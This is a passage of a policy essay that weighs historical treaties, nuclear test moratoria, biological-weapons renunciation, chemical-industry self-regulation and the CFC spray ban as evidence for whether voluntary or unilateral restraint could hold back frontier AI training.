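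Later agreements fit the argument less well. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons in Europe, and the first strategic arms reduction treaty, START, cut warheads by about 40 percent. Neither had enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts look deep only in comparison with what the Soviet Union would have built, and that the political system behind those plans no longer existed. This is a reasonable answer for START, which the two sides signed months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but it is less convincing for the missile treaty, because few people expected a collapse in 1987. A deep agreement without formal enforcement therefore seems possible, at least when a government's aims have changed.

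Downs and colleagues draw their best evidence from trade. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country accused of breaking the rules could veto the ruling against it, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed on much deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues believe the deeper commitments would have been impossible without this change. They can't rule out that a growing enthusiasm for trade led governments to want both. Still, governments that expected everyone to comply without enforcement would have had little reason to give up their vetoes.

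### What 224 studies of treaties found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest assessment of treaties' effects attempted so far. The team searched 11 databases and sorted through 24,096 records (Hoffman, Democracy Without Borders) to find 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. The studies measured outcomes ranging from trade to torture. To compare them, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty).

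Only treaties on trade and finance were consistently found to have their intended effects. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports how many treaties in each field had a mechanism for penalising members that broke the rules.

| Field | Treaties studied | With an enforcement mechanism | Measurable intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No |
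| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No |

Some results ran against the treaties' aims. Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards because they face few consequences for breaking them. Selection can therefore make a treaty look worse than it is, as well as better. If governments sign while their behaviour is deteriorating, researchers may attribute to the treaty a decline that had already begun.

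The review's most relevant result for AI is that, outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only one of four treaty features associated with greater effectiveness. Enforcement means measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. The other three features were transparency, oversight and complaint procedures. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, except in trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort.

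That advice is stronger than the evidence supports. The counts in the table imply that only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement mechanisms, and both were environmental. They may differ from the other 31 in many ways, such as their subject, the number of states involved or how easily a state could comply. The finding agrees with game theory and with Downs and colleagues' argument, which makes it more believable, but it is not conclusive by itself.

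The review's use of Z-statistics also limits what it can establish, because a Z-statistic divides an estimated effect by its standard error and so doesn't show how large the effect is. An estimated improvement of 1 percentage point with a standard error of 0.25 has a Z-statistic of 4, while an improvement of 10 points with a standard error of 10 has a Z-statistic of 1. The first is much easier to distinguish from zero, although the second might matter far more. A treaty without a measurable effect may have done nothing, or researchers may have lacked the data to detect what it did. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge this, writing that many treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied".

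Two other limits of the review matter for AI. It covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out agreements such as SALT, which are the closest parallel to a deal between the United States and China. It also counted only enforcement written into the treaty, which Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* describes as the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority. Downs and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include one state punishing another on its own, as the United States has done under domestic laws that back up fishery and wildlife agreements. The review would have counted a treaty that provided no penalty as unenforced, even if a government threatened to cut off a violator's chips.

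Treaties negotiated among fewer countries seemed to do better. In Nautilus, Poirier contrasts treaties that have hundreds of signatories with those among "less than five countries or so", and suggests that small groups may share more views or feel more accountable. The review's evidence for this pattern is only suggestive, and selection could also explain it, since a few like-minded states would find it easier to agree and to comply. Still, the pattern is some reason to start an AI agreement with the few governments that matter most.

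The review also found larger effects when researchers measured a treaty's impact from signing than from ratification or the date it became law. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal obligation does. If so, a public commitment without legal force might achieve part of what a treaty does. But governments that were about to change anyway would also sign first and improve soon afterwards, which would produce the same pattern even if signing had no influence.

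### A voluntary programme in the chemical industry

Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, had much in common with the voluntary frameworks of AI companies. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The largest companies realised they could not restore trust by acting alone. In 1989 their trade association required all of its roughly 180 members to adopt the programme's principles and more than 100 management practices.

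The programme had rules for how companies organised their work but set no limits on pollution. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. A company could comply by redesigning a factory or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, its chief executive signed the assessment, and nobody outside had to verify it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership but had never done so for poor performance.

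King and Lenox describe two opposite predictions about such a programme. Companies might learn from one another, adopt new norms and put pressure on laggards. Alternatively, poor performers might join to hide among better ones, making it harder for the public to tell them apart. Broad participation would then weaken the reputational pressure on which Amodei's race to the top depends.

They compared members with chemical companies outside the programme. In one model, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. In another, which tracked each facility over time to control for its permanent characteristics, membership made no statistically significant difference. In 2002 Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that the industry had been getting cleaner overall, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. A company could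 therefore point to real improvements after joining that it would have made anyway.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, considered this result inconclusive because the second model relied on the few facilities that had changed their membership status. The data on changes in production were also unreliable, because a plant whose output fell by 20 percent might report the ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assembled new data for 1988 to 2001 on 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms and used the number of employees as a rough measure of output.

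Their main improvement was a way to deal with selection. A chemical company joins Responsible Care as a whole, often for reasons unrelated to a particular plant. For example, pressure from regulators on a Dow plant in New Jersey may make joining more attractive to Dow, which also makes its plant in Louisiana a member. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used such circumstances at a firm's other plants to predict membership, then estimated how membership affected pollution at the plant in question. This works only if cleaner technology in New Jersey doesn't also make it easier to clean up in Louisiana, an assumption they tested but could not prove.

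When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared similar plants and corrected for selection, members of Responsible Care did no better on average than non-members at reducing air pollution, measured relative to size and weighted by toxicity. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised this kind of pollution by 7 to 9 percent, which is more than the industry's average reduction in a year. A few plants reduced pollution because of the programme, but many more increased it. In the raw figures, members had appeared to do much better, reducing pollution by 11.8 percent a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6 percent for non-members. The published version of the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), enlarged the sample to 3,278 plants.

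Other voluntary programmes have done better. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) say researchers are sharply divided, with some finding voluntary programmes quite effective at reducing pollution and others considering them useless or even harmful. Results also differ among studies of Responsible Care. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants and uses a similar method, and later researchers cite it as evidence that self-regulation can improve performance.

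A difference between accidents and pollution would make sense, because an explosion can destroy a company's own factory and kill its own workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A company therefore has good reason to use what it learns about preventing explosions. In AI, this would make voluntary programmes more promising for protecting a developer's own weights and systems than for delaying a profitable training run.

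### Audits, expulsion and the threat of regulation

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger concluded that governments should not rely on programmes without outside certification or penalties. Responsible Care lacked both, so its record cannot show which one it needed more. The association later added outside checks and, from 2005, required every member to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The pollution results end in 2001, so they cover only the version of the programme in which companies assessed themselves.

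An audit can expose a company that has changed nothing, but someone still has to act on the finding. Expelling the company deprives it of the programme's good name, but it may lose little if neither customers nor regulators care about membership. An expelled developer can also go on training models, which is a problem where a single holdout is dangerous. The antitrust doubts about a joint slowdown also apply to penalties, because competition law, as King and Lenox note, often restricts how far companies can penalise one another for breaking a joint agreement.

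A government can supply the penalty that a voluntary programme lacks. American nuclear power companies regulate one another through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice chose to give its assessment of a member to the federal nuclear regulator, which then carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The programme began voluntarily, but its members knew that the regulator could close their plants. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) write that regulators in Japan and Europe can use the threat of stricter rules to encourage companies to join voluntary programmes. Mexico instead rewards companies that hold a certificate of clean operation by letting them put off inspections and possible fines.

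It would be hard to measure how well such an arrangement worked in AI. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could study Responsible Care because many chemical companies never joined. They point out that in industries with only a few large companies, almost all usually join at about the same time, which leaves nobody to compare them with. The same would happen if the few frontier developers all signed a pledge in the same month. Researchers could check whether the developers kept the pledge, but would have to estimate its depth from evidence such as earlier training plans.

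The Financial Action Task Force's standards are not law, but governments have a reason to comply because foreign banks pay attention to its public lists of countries with weak controls. The Convention on the Rights of the Child lacks this pressure, although it is binding. This pressure doesn't prove that the task force reduces money laundering, since governments can pass the recommended laws without applying them.

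Cloud companies could create a similar incentive in AI by refusing to rent chips to any developer that failed an outside audit. This could work without a treaty, although a developer with its own data centres could ignore it. It would also depend on suppliers being willing to turn away customers, and no developer can make them willing just by pausing its own training.

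## Unilateral restraint in weapons programmes

Governments have unilaterally restrained their weapons programmes several times since 1945. Their situation resembled an AI race more than the chemical companies' situation did, since each side feared that the other would pull ahead and no authority could make either keep its word. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, examine three of these cases for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. They find that a unilateral step is faster and more flexible than a treaty, but usually lacks agreed verification and is easy to reverse.

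The selection problem applies here too, because governments may mainly give up weapons they no longer want. A case is therefore stronger evidence when the country that moved first gave up a weapon it still valued.

### The test moratorium of 1958–1961

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It gave up little at first, since it had just finished a large series of tests and the United States was about to begin one. Even so, the announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded by agreeing with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to hold a conference of scientists on how to detect tests.

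The Americans and the British kept testing that summer, and the Soviet Union resumed in the autumn. By early November, all three had stopped while they negotiated a permanent ban. The earlier Soviet pause had not brought an immediate halt by all three, but it had helped start the talks that led to the November halt.

The moratorium's drawbacks grew the longer it lasted. Time reported in 1959 that it was seriously hindering American research on compact weapons with less fallout. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an extension, but Eisenhower overruled them. At the end of that year he declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first.

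Other countries could easily detect a large explosion in the atmosphere, but not a small one underground, so the United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Soviet leaders feared spying, which might reveal that they had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons they could deliver. An AI developer that had overstated its progress would have a similar reason to keep evaluators out.

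On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly began an extensive series of nuclear tests, including an explosion of about 50 megatons. This ended a moratorium that had lasted almost three years without producing a treaty. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks later. France had never joined the moratorium and tested its first bomb during it. A test series as large as the Soviet one takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready during the moratorium. An AI company could similarly stop training but keep collecting data and installing chips for its next run.

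### Kennedy's pledge of June 1963

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He stopped first, but could resume if another state tested. The pledge did little to hold back the American weapons programme in the short term, because the United States had completed a large test series in the Pacific the previous year and could continue testing underground. A breach would have been obvious, since an atmospheric test spreads radioactive debris across borders.

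Negotiators in Moscow initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty only 45 days after Kennedy's speech. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that, the day after the initialling, Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that it was the best statement by an American president since Roosevelt. But Kennedy had announced the Moscow talks in the same speech, so the two governments had already agreed to negotiate. Public fear of fallout was also pushing them towards a treaty. His pledge probably increased goodwill between the two governments, but both had other reasons to want a deal.

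Kennedy did not expect his example to be enough. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes him as calling the declaration "no substitute for a formal binding treaty", though he hoped it would help achieve one.

The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests, which allowed the negotiators to avoid the dispute over inspections. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* reports that 113 countries signed after the original three, but France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty moved its members' testing underground more than it reduced it. The United States alone conducted hundreds more underground tests, and both superpowers continued to develop new warheads.

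### The Soviet moratorium of 1985–1987

Mikhail Gorbachev went further than Kennedy by halting all Soviet nuclear explosions, including underground ones, from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt lasted about 19 months, during which the United States conducted more than 20 tests.

American officials believed that the Soviet Union had given up nothing in the first few months. President Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would keep the United States from catching up. Bidgood and Revill add that the Soviet Union was near the end of a modernisation programme, whereas the United States was in the middle of one.

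The testing halt became harder to sustain each time Gorbachev extended it. In August 1986, analysts at FBIS (1986), the American service that monitored foreign broadcasts, noticed that he was making unusual efforts to justify it to the Soviet public and thought he might be under pressure to resume testing. By December, Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues (1986), a group of senior officials that included the defence minister, had proposed announcing a return to testing after the first American test of 1987. The Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted a Soviet statement that the country "cannot show unilateral restraint indefinitely". The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after the United States carried out its first test that year.

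Gorbachev had tried to make his restraint more persuasive in two ways. In December 1985 he wrote to Reagan that the Soviet Union would admit American inspectors if the United States joined the moratorium, an offer that Time considered remarkable after 25 years of Soviet refusals. In March 1986 he threatened to end the moratorium after the next American explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. The United States tested again, but Gorbachev extended the moratorium anyway, which made the threat look empty.

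Reagan's advisers distrusted Gorbachev. They remembered 1961, and Jack Matlock, later ambassador to Moscow, wrote that they were determined "never to be taken in again". Gorbachev had also gone on television a day after writing privately to Reagan, which they took as a sign that he wanted publicity rather than an agreement. But Reagan had also concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as its security depended on nuclear weapons. He would have had that reason to test even if he had trusted Gorbachev completely, so no Soviet sacrifice was likely to overcome it.

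The moratorium had some effect later. Soviet and American experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing. In 1988 they measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 the two governments ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground tests. The historian Alan Collins argues that Gorbachev's persistence began to reduce Western distrust, roughly as Osgood's theory of graduated steps would predict. But these treaties were much weaker than a ban, and Reagan had been seeking better verification for them before the moratorium began.

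### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines and take its strategic bombers off alert. He said he would do all this whether or not Moscow responded. Koch (2012) writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that by the end of the next day, for the first time in more than 30 years, no American bombers were on alert.

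Gorbachev replied eight days after Bush's speech with a similar list and a few additions, including a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Bush and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, each announced further cuts the following January. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the country's largest numerical reduction in so short a time, though other decisions also contributed.

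The 1991 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives are the best historical example of voluntary restraint taking the place of a treaty. The United States made deep cuts to its short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union, the only rival that mattered, joined almost immediately. There is still no legally binding agreement on these weapons.

But neither side gave up much that it wanted to keep. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* reported that conventional explosives could by then do almost everything the army had once needed short-range nuclear weapons for. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, privately called one of the missiles Bush cancelled "a terrible program". A failed coup in Moscow the month before had also made Washington worry about who controlled thousands of Soviet nuclear artillery shells. The United States would be safer if the Soviet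 Union withdrew them, and could encourage this by giving up weapons it hardly needed.

Moscow had its own reasons to accept, because it was in an economic crisis and one Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles. The National Security Archive (2016) found that Bush had taken up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. This was an assurance game, and Bush's announcement showed Gorbachev that mutual restraint was possible. Bush also briefed Gorbachev by telephone before the televised announcement, which may have helped avoid the suspicion of 1985.

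Compliance is harder to judge. Outsiders could see that bombers had left their alert areas, but not how many warheads remained in storage. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes the commitments as politically rather than legally binding, and impossible to verify.

### Nuclear testing without a treaty in force

Gorbachev's nuclear test halt of October 1991 succeeded where his earlier one had failed. The physicist Frank von Hippel credits the halt and Yeltsin's extension of it with prompting members of both parties in Congress to introduce a law that suspended American tests. Bush signed it in October 1992, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since. The example worked because the Cold War was over and Congress could act on it even though Bush had not wanted to stop testing.

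The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The halt to testing therefore depends largely on national promises, although signatories to a treaty are expected not to defeat its purpose.

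Voluntary moratoriums on nuclear testing have lasted surprisingly well. Since 1998, only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon. India and Pakistan declared moratoriums after their tests that year and have kept them through repeated crises, as Rabia Akhtar notes in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study.

For the United States, the moratorium also protects an advantage. The country had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests by 1992, about half the world's total, and can draw on that experience in computer simulations. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would too, giving them a chance to catch up. An AI freeze that left the leading developer ahead would also protect its advantage, so the leader might readily offer it and its rivals might refuse.

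In October 2025 President Trump put the moratorium in doubt by ordering the United States to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries (TRT World, *Russia and China alarmed by US resumption of nuclear testing*). It was unclear what he meant. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that he gave the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy conducts such tests and routinely does so without a nuclear explosion. A week later President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would respond if the United States or another signatory tested, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk.

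In February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, a senior American official, said the United States would match what he described as secret Chinese and Russian nuclear tests, though he ruled out a return to huge atmospheric explosions (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). He claimed that China had set off an explosion on 22 June 2020. China called the accusation an outright lie, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies found no conclusive evidence in satellite images.

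The treaty organisation's monitors could not settle whether China had carried out the alleged test, because they can detect only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT. The United States put the test at ten tonnes, according to HotNews.ro's *Rusia avertizează asupra unui „efect de domino”*. A suspicion that nobody could disprove gave the United States a reason to end more than 30 years of restraint.

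By mid-November 2026 neither the United States nor Russia had announced an explosive nuclear test. In September the NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads, had set off only conventional explosives underground in Nevada, to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Vedomosti reported on 15 November that a Russian envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, had said Russia was keeping its moratorium but would respond if the United States tested. Each government has thus made its restraint conditional on the other's, and they disagree about what counts as a test and whether one has already happened.

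### Warhead limits after New START

The last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine kept them from returning to normal.

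In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the United States never formally accepted. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In March, Dmitry Stefanovich, another contributor to Bidgood and Revill's annex, judged that both countries still seemed to be informally observing the limits.

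Talks on a replacement made little progress. When the six months ended in August, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue. The newspaper wrote that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In October the Kremlin said that its offer had still received no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. China refuses to join because its arsenal is much smaller. But in November the American ambassador to NATO suggested that a new treaty with all the nuclear states was possible, RIA Novosti reported.

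It is too early to know whether the limits will last. If they do, the treaty will still be much of the reason, because New START gave both sides a precise number to observe and years of inspection data to judge each other by. A voluntary limit on AI training would have no such number or data unless someone negotiated them first.

An earlier Russian offer ended similarly. In 2019, after the United States announced that it was leaving the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Russia promised not to deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States had accused Russia of violating the treaty with such a missile and showed no interest in the offer. Russia ended its moratorium in August 2025. Stefanovich believes that it somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe, but acknowledges that Russia may simply have been unable to build more missiles.

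### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence. The decision was unconditional, and the United States made it hard to reverse by destroying its entire stockpile. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had reached fruition after 25 years of work.

Nixon gave up little of military value when he renounced biological weapons. His scientific advisers had concluded that they were slow, unreliable in the field and hard to store. The United States also had a large nuclear arsenal to deter an attack, and it kept its chemical weapons. Protests against its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam made a gesture attractive, as did the fear that poorer countries might acquire biological weapons cheaply. Nixon was privately dismissive of the treaty that followed.

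To let others see what it was doing, the United States publicised the destruction of its stocks and invited the Soviet health minister to a former weapons facility, which he visited. This did not persuade the Soviet military. Sergei Rogov, a senior Russian academic, later told Western historians that the military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States had done to prove them.

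The example did work diplomatically, though. The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it accepted a separate ban on biological ones. That August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts, which left out much of the substance of an earlier British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1972, had no means of verification.

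After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian research institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

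The main rival broke a binding treaty for 17 years, even though the treaty had followed a genuine example that looked like a real sacrifice. Without verification, the treaty was no better than a pledge at stopping the violation. Cooperation in the repeated game described earlier could not survive a detection lag anywhere near that long. The damage was limited because the United States no longer wanted biological weapons and did not lose a race by giving them up, but an AI developer deceived for even two years could lose its entire lead.

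### Anti-satellite missile tests

In April 2022 the United States pledged not to destroy satellites in missile tests. Five months earlier Russia had blown up one of its own satellites, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The United States gave up little by making the pledge, since it had not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008 and kept interceptors that could do so. It also had more satellites to protect from debris than any other country. A breach would be easy to notice because radars and telescopes in many countries could detect the fragments.

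In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to join the United States in committing not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. More than 35 states have made the commitment, but most of them had no ability to conduct such tests. Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained. They are the only countries besides the United States that have destroyed satellites with missiles.

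Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, blames the response partly on who proposed the idea. In his contribution to Bidgood and Revill's annex, he argues that Moscow and Beijing now oppose even sensible measures if they come from Washington, and that countries outside the rivalry should lead instead. American AI companies may have the same difficulty in China.

Fifty-four space companies from 17 countries have endorsed the commitment. In 2025 Italy proposed that governments consider a legally binding version, but no treaty has followed so far.

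### How AI differs from these weapons

Many of these promises concerned events that other countries could observe, such as an atmospheric nuclear explosion or the shattering of a satellite, which are visible from thousands of kilometres away. A training run is harder to observe because a data centre may look the same whether it is training a frontier model or serving customers. In this respect AI is closer to biology, where the Soviet Union hid a weapons programme among civilian laboratories.

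In most cases, what the leaders gave up also had little military value. Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral steps have a better chance when weapons development has levelled off and both sides are at a similar stage. Frontier AI has not levelled off, and governments expect it to become more useful. The American position in 1985 is therefore a better guide to how a rival might respond than the Soviet position in 1991. Disarmament in 1991 also saved both governments money, while a company that delays a model loses revenue.

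Finally, presidents and general secretaries controlled these weapons. Bush could take every bomber off alert in a day. No American president has similar command over the private companies that train frontier models, and a chief executive can stop only their own company. Executives can set an example more easily because they don't have to persuade generals or legislators, but a rival government can't assume that one company's restraint reflects its country's intentions.

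| Case | Participation | Depth | Compliance | Treaty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–1961 | Three of the four nuclear powers by 1960 | Considerable; it delayed new weapons | Lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed | None directly; a partial ban in 1963 |
| Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, 1963 | Soviet Union and Britain joined by treaty; France and China did not | Moderate; tests moved underground | Good among treaty members | Yes, initialled within seven weeks |
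| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–1987 | No other nuclear power | Shallow at first, then costly | Kept for 19 months | Older limits on test size ratified in 1990 |
| Nuclear initiatives, 1991 | Both superpowers | Large cuts, but mostly in unwanted weapons | Partly visible, never verified | None on short-range weapons |
| Halt to nuclear tests since the 1990s | Nearly all nuclear states; not North Korea | Low for the United States, higher for states with fewer tests | No openly declared test by the major powers since 1996; disputed claims of small ones | Signed in 1996, not in force |
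| New START limits after February 2026 | United States and Russia, informally | Uncertain | Apparently kept in March; no inspections | None so far |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Most states, through the convention | Low military cost to the United States | Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale | Yes, in 1972, without verification |
| Anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | More than 35 states; not Russia, China or India | Very low for most members | No known breach by a member | None so far |

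## Unilateral restraint in pollution control and biology

In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), nine years before a treaty limited these chemicals. Manufacturers reported their sales before and after both the ban and the treaty, so it is unusually easy to compare the effects of one country's restraint with those of the treaty. Climate policy and biology provide less clear comparisons.

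### The American ban on CFC sprays

CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and did not burn, so companies used them to propel sprays, cool refrigerators and make foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs could drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. According to the economist Bohm, sprays accounted for 62 percent of American use that year, which made them the obvious place to start cutting.

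Companies began giving up CFC propellants before the federal government banned them. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using them, and other consumer brands followed, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). By 1977 American sprays released about 300 million pounds of fluorocarbons a year, down from 511 million in 1973, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). This resembled Amodei's race to the top. Customers cared about the issue, and pumps and other propellants were cheap. But a dozen states were also considering bills to regulate CFCs, so companies had reason to expect a law.

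In January 1978, Sweden became the first country to ban CFC sprays, according to Today in Conservation, and American agencies ordered their own phase-out in March. Bohm thought other countries might well follow, since the ban seemed to do little harm to consumers or jobs. A few did, but the European Community settled in 1979 for a voluntary agreement to limit production, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*.

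The table adds together worldwide sales of the two main CFCs, from UNFCCC's *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* and *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (both 2002). It leaves out sales by companies that did not report them.

| Sales in thousands of tonnes | 1976 | 1982 | 1987 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosol sprays | 432 | 208 | 225 | 2 |
| Foams | 112 | 177 | 291 | 8 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 155 | 180 | 247 | 19 |
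| Other uses | 52 | 34 | 44 | 5 |
| Total | 751 | 599 | 807 | 34 |

CFC sales for sprays halved by 1982, and total CFC sales fell by a fifth. By 1987 the total was 7 percent higher than in 1976, because growth in foams and cooling had more than offset the drop in sprays. Other countries, taken together, also showed little sign of following the American example on sprays. Worldwide sales for sprays fell by about 142,000 tonnes between 1977 and 1982. The American phase-out could explain most of that fall, since American sprays were releasing about 136,000 tonnes a year at the start of the period.

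Other uses grew mainly because people bought more refrigerators, car air conditioners and insulation, none of which the ban covered, but the ban may have contributed. Maxwell and Briscoe report that it left American producers with too much capacity, which kept prices flat in real terms for more than a decade and made CFCs cheaper for everyone else. European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. Hoel's warning that others may offset a leader's restraint fits this case fairly well.

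The ban also made further regulation harder. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the controls to other uses, but public interest had faded once CFCs were gone from sprays. Scientists had much lowered their estimates of the likely ozone loss, and the Reagan administration disliked the idea. The ban had shown that people could do without CFC sprays, but it led to little else for several years.

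### What the Montreal Protocol added

British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol. Its original terms were modest. According to the Clinton White House, members had to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels by 1989 and halve it by 1998, while developing countries that used few CFCs had ten more years.

Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 Montreal Protocol a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution that later revisions made effective. An unusual voting rule made the protocol easier to strengthen. DeSombre explains in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000) that two thirds of the members could tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list, and that the change then bound all members, including those that had voted against it. A leader acting alone can tighten only its own limits, but the protocol's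 members used this rule to turn the 50 percent cut in developed countries into a complete phase-out by 1996.

Two other provisions brought countries into the protocol. The first restricted trade with non-members. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later had to stop importing some products containing them. Brack notes that non-members were exempt if they could show they were meeting the same limits. The restrictions also made it less attractive to move production abroad.

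The trade restrictions put pressure on countries that wanted to buy CFCs, but China and India could make their own. DeSombre writes that Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC-using developing countries to join the treaty before governments created a fund to help developing countries. By one estimate, China and India would have accounted for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008. MIRI's proposal to deny AI chips to outsiders has the same weakness, because it would put less pressure on China as Chinese factories learned to make advanced chips.

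Paying developing countries to give up CFCs worked better than the American spray ban, which had offered China and India nothing and left them free to keep using a cheap chemical. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries paid developing ones to switch, and gave both groups equal representation on its executive committee. China joined the protocol soon afterwards and India in 1992. By early 1999 rich countries had contributed more than $847 million to the fund.

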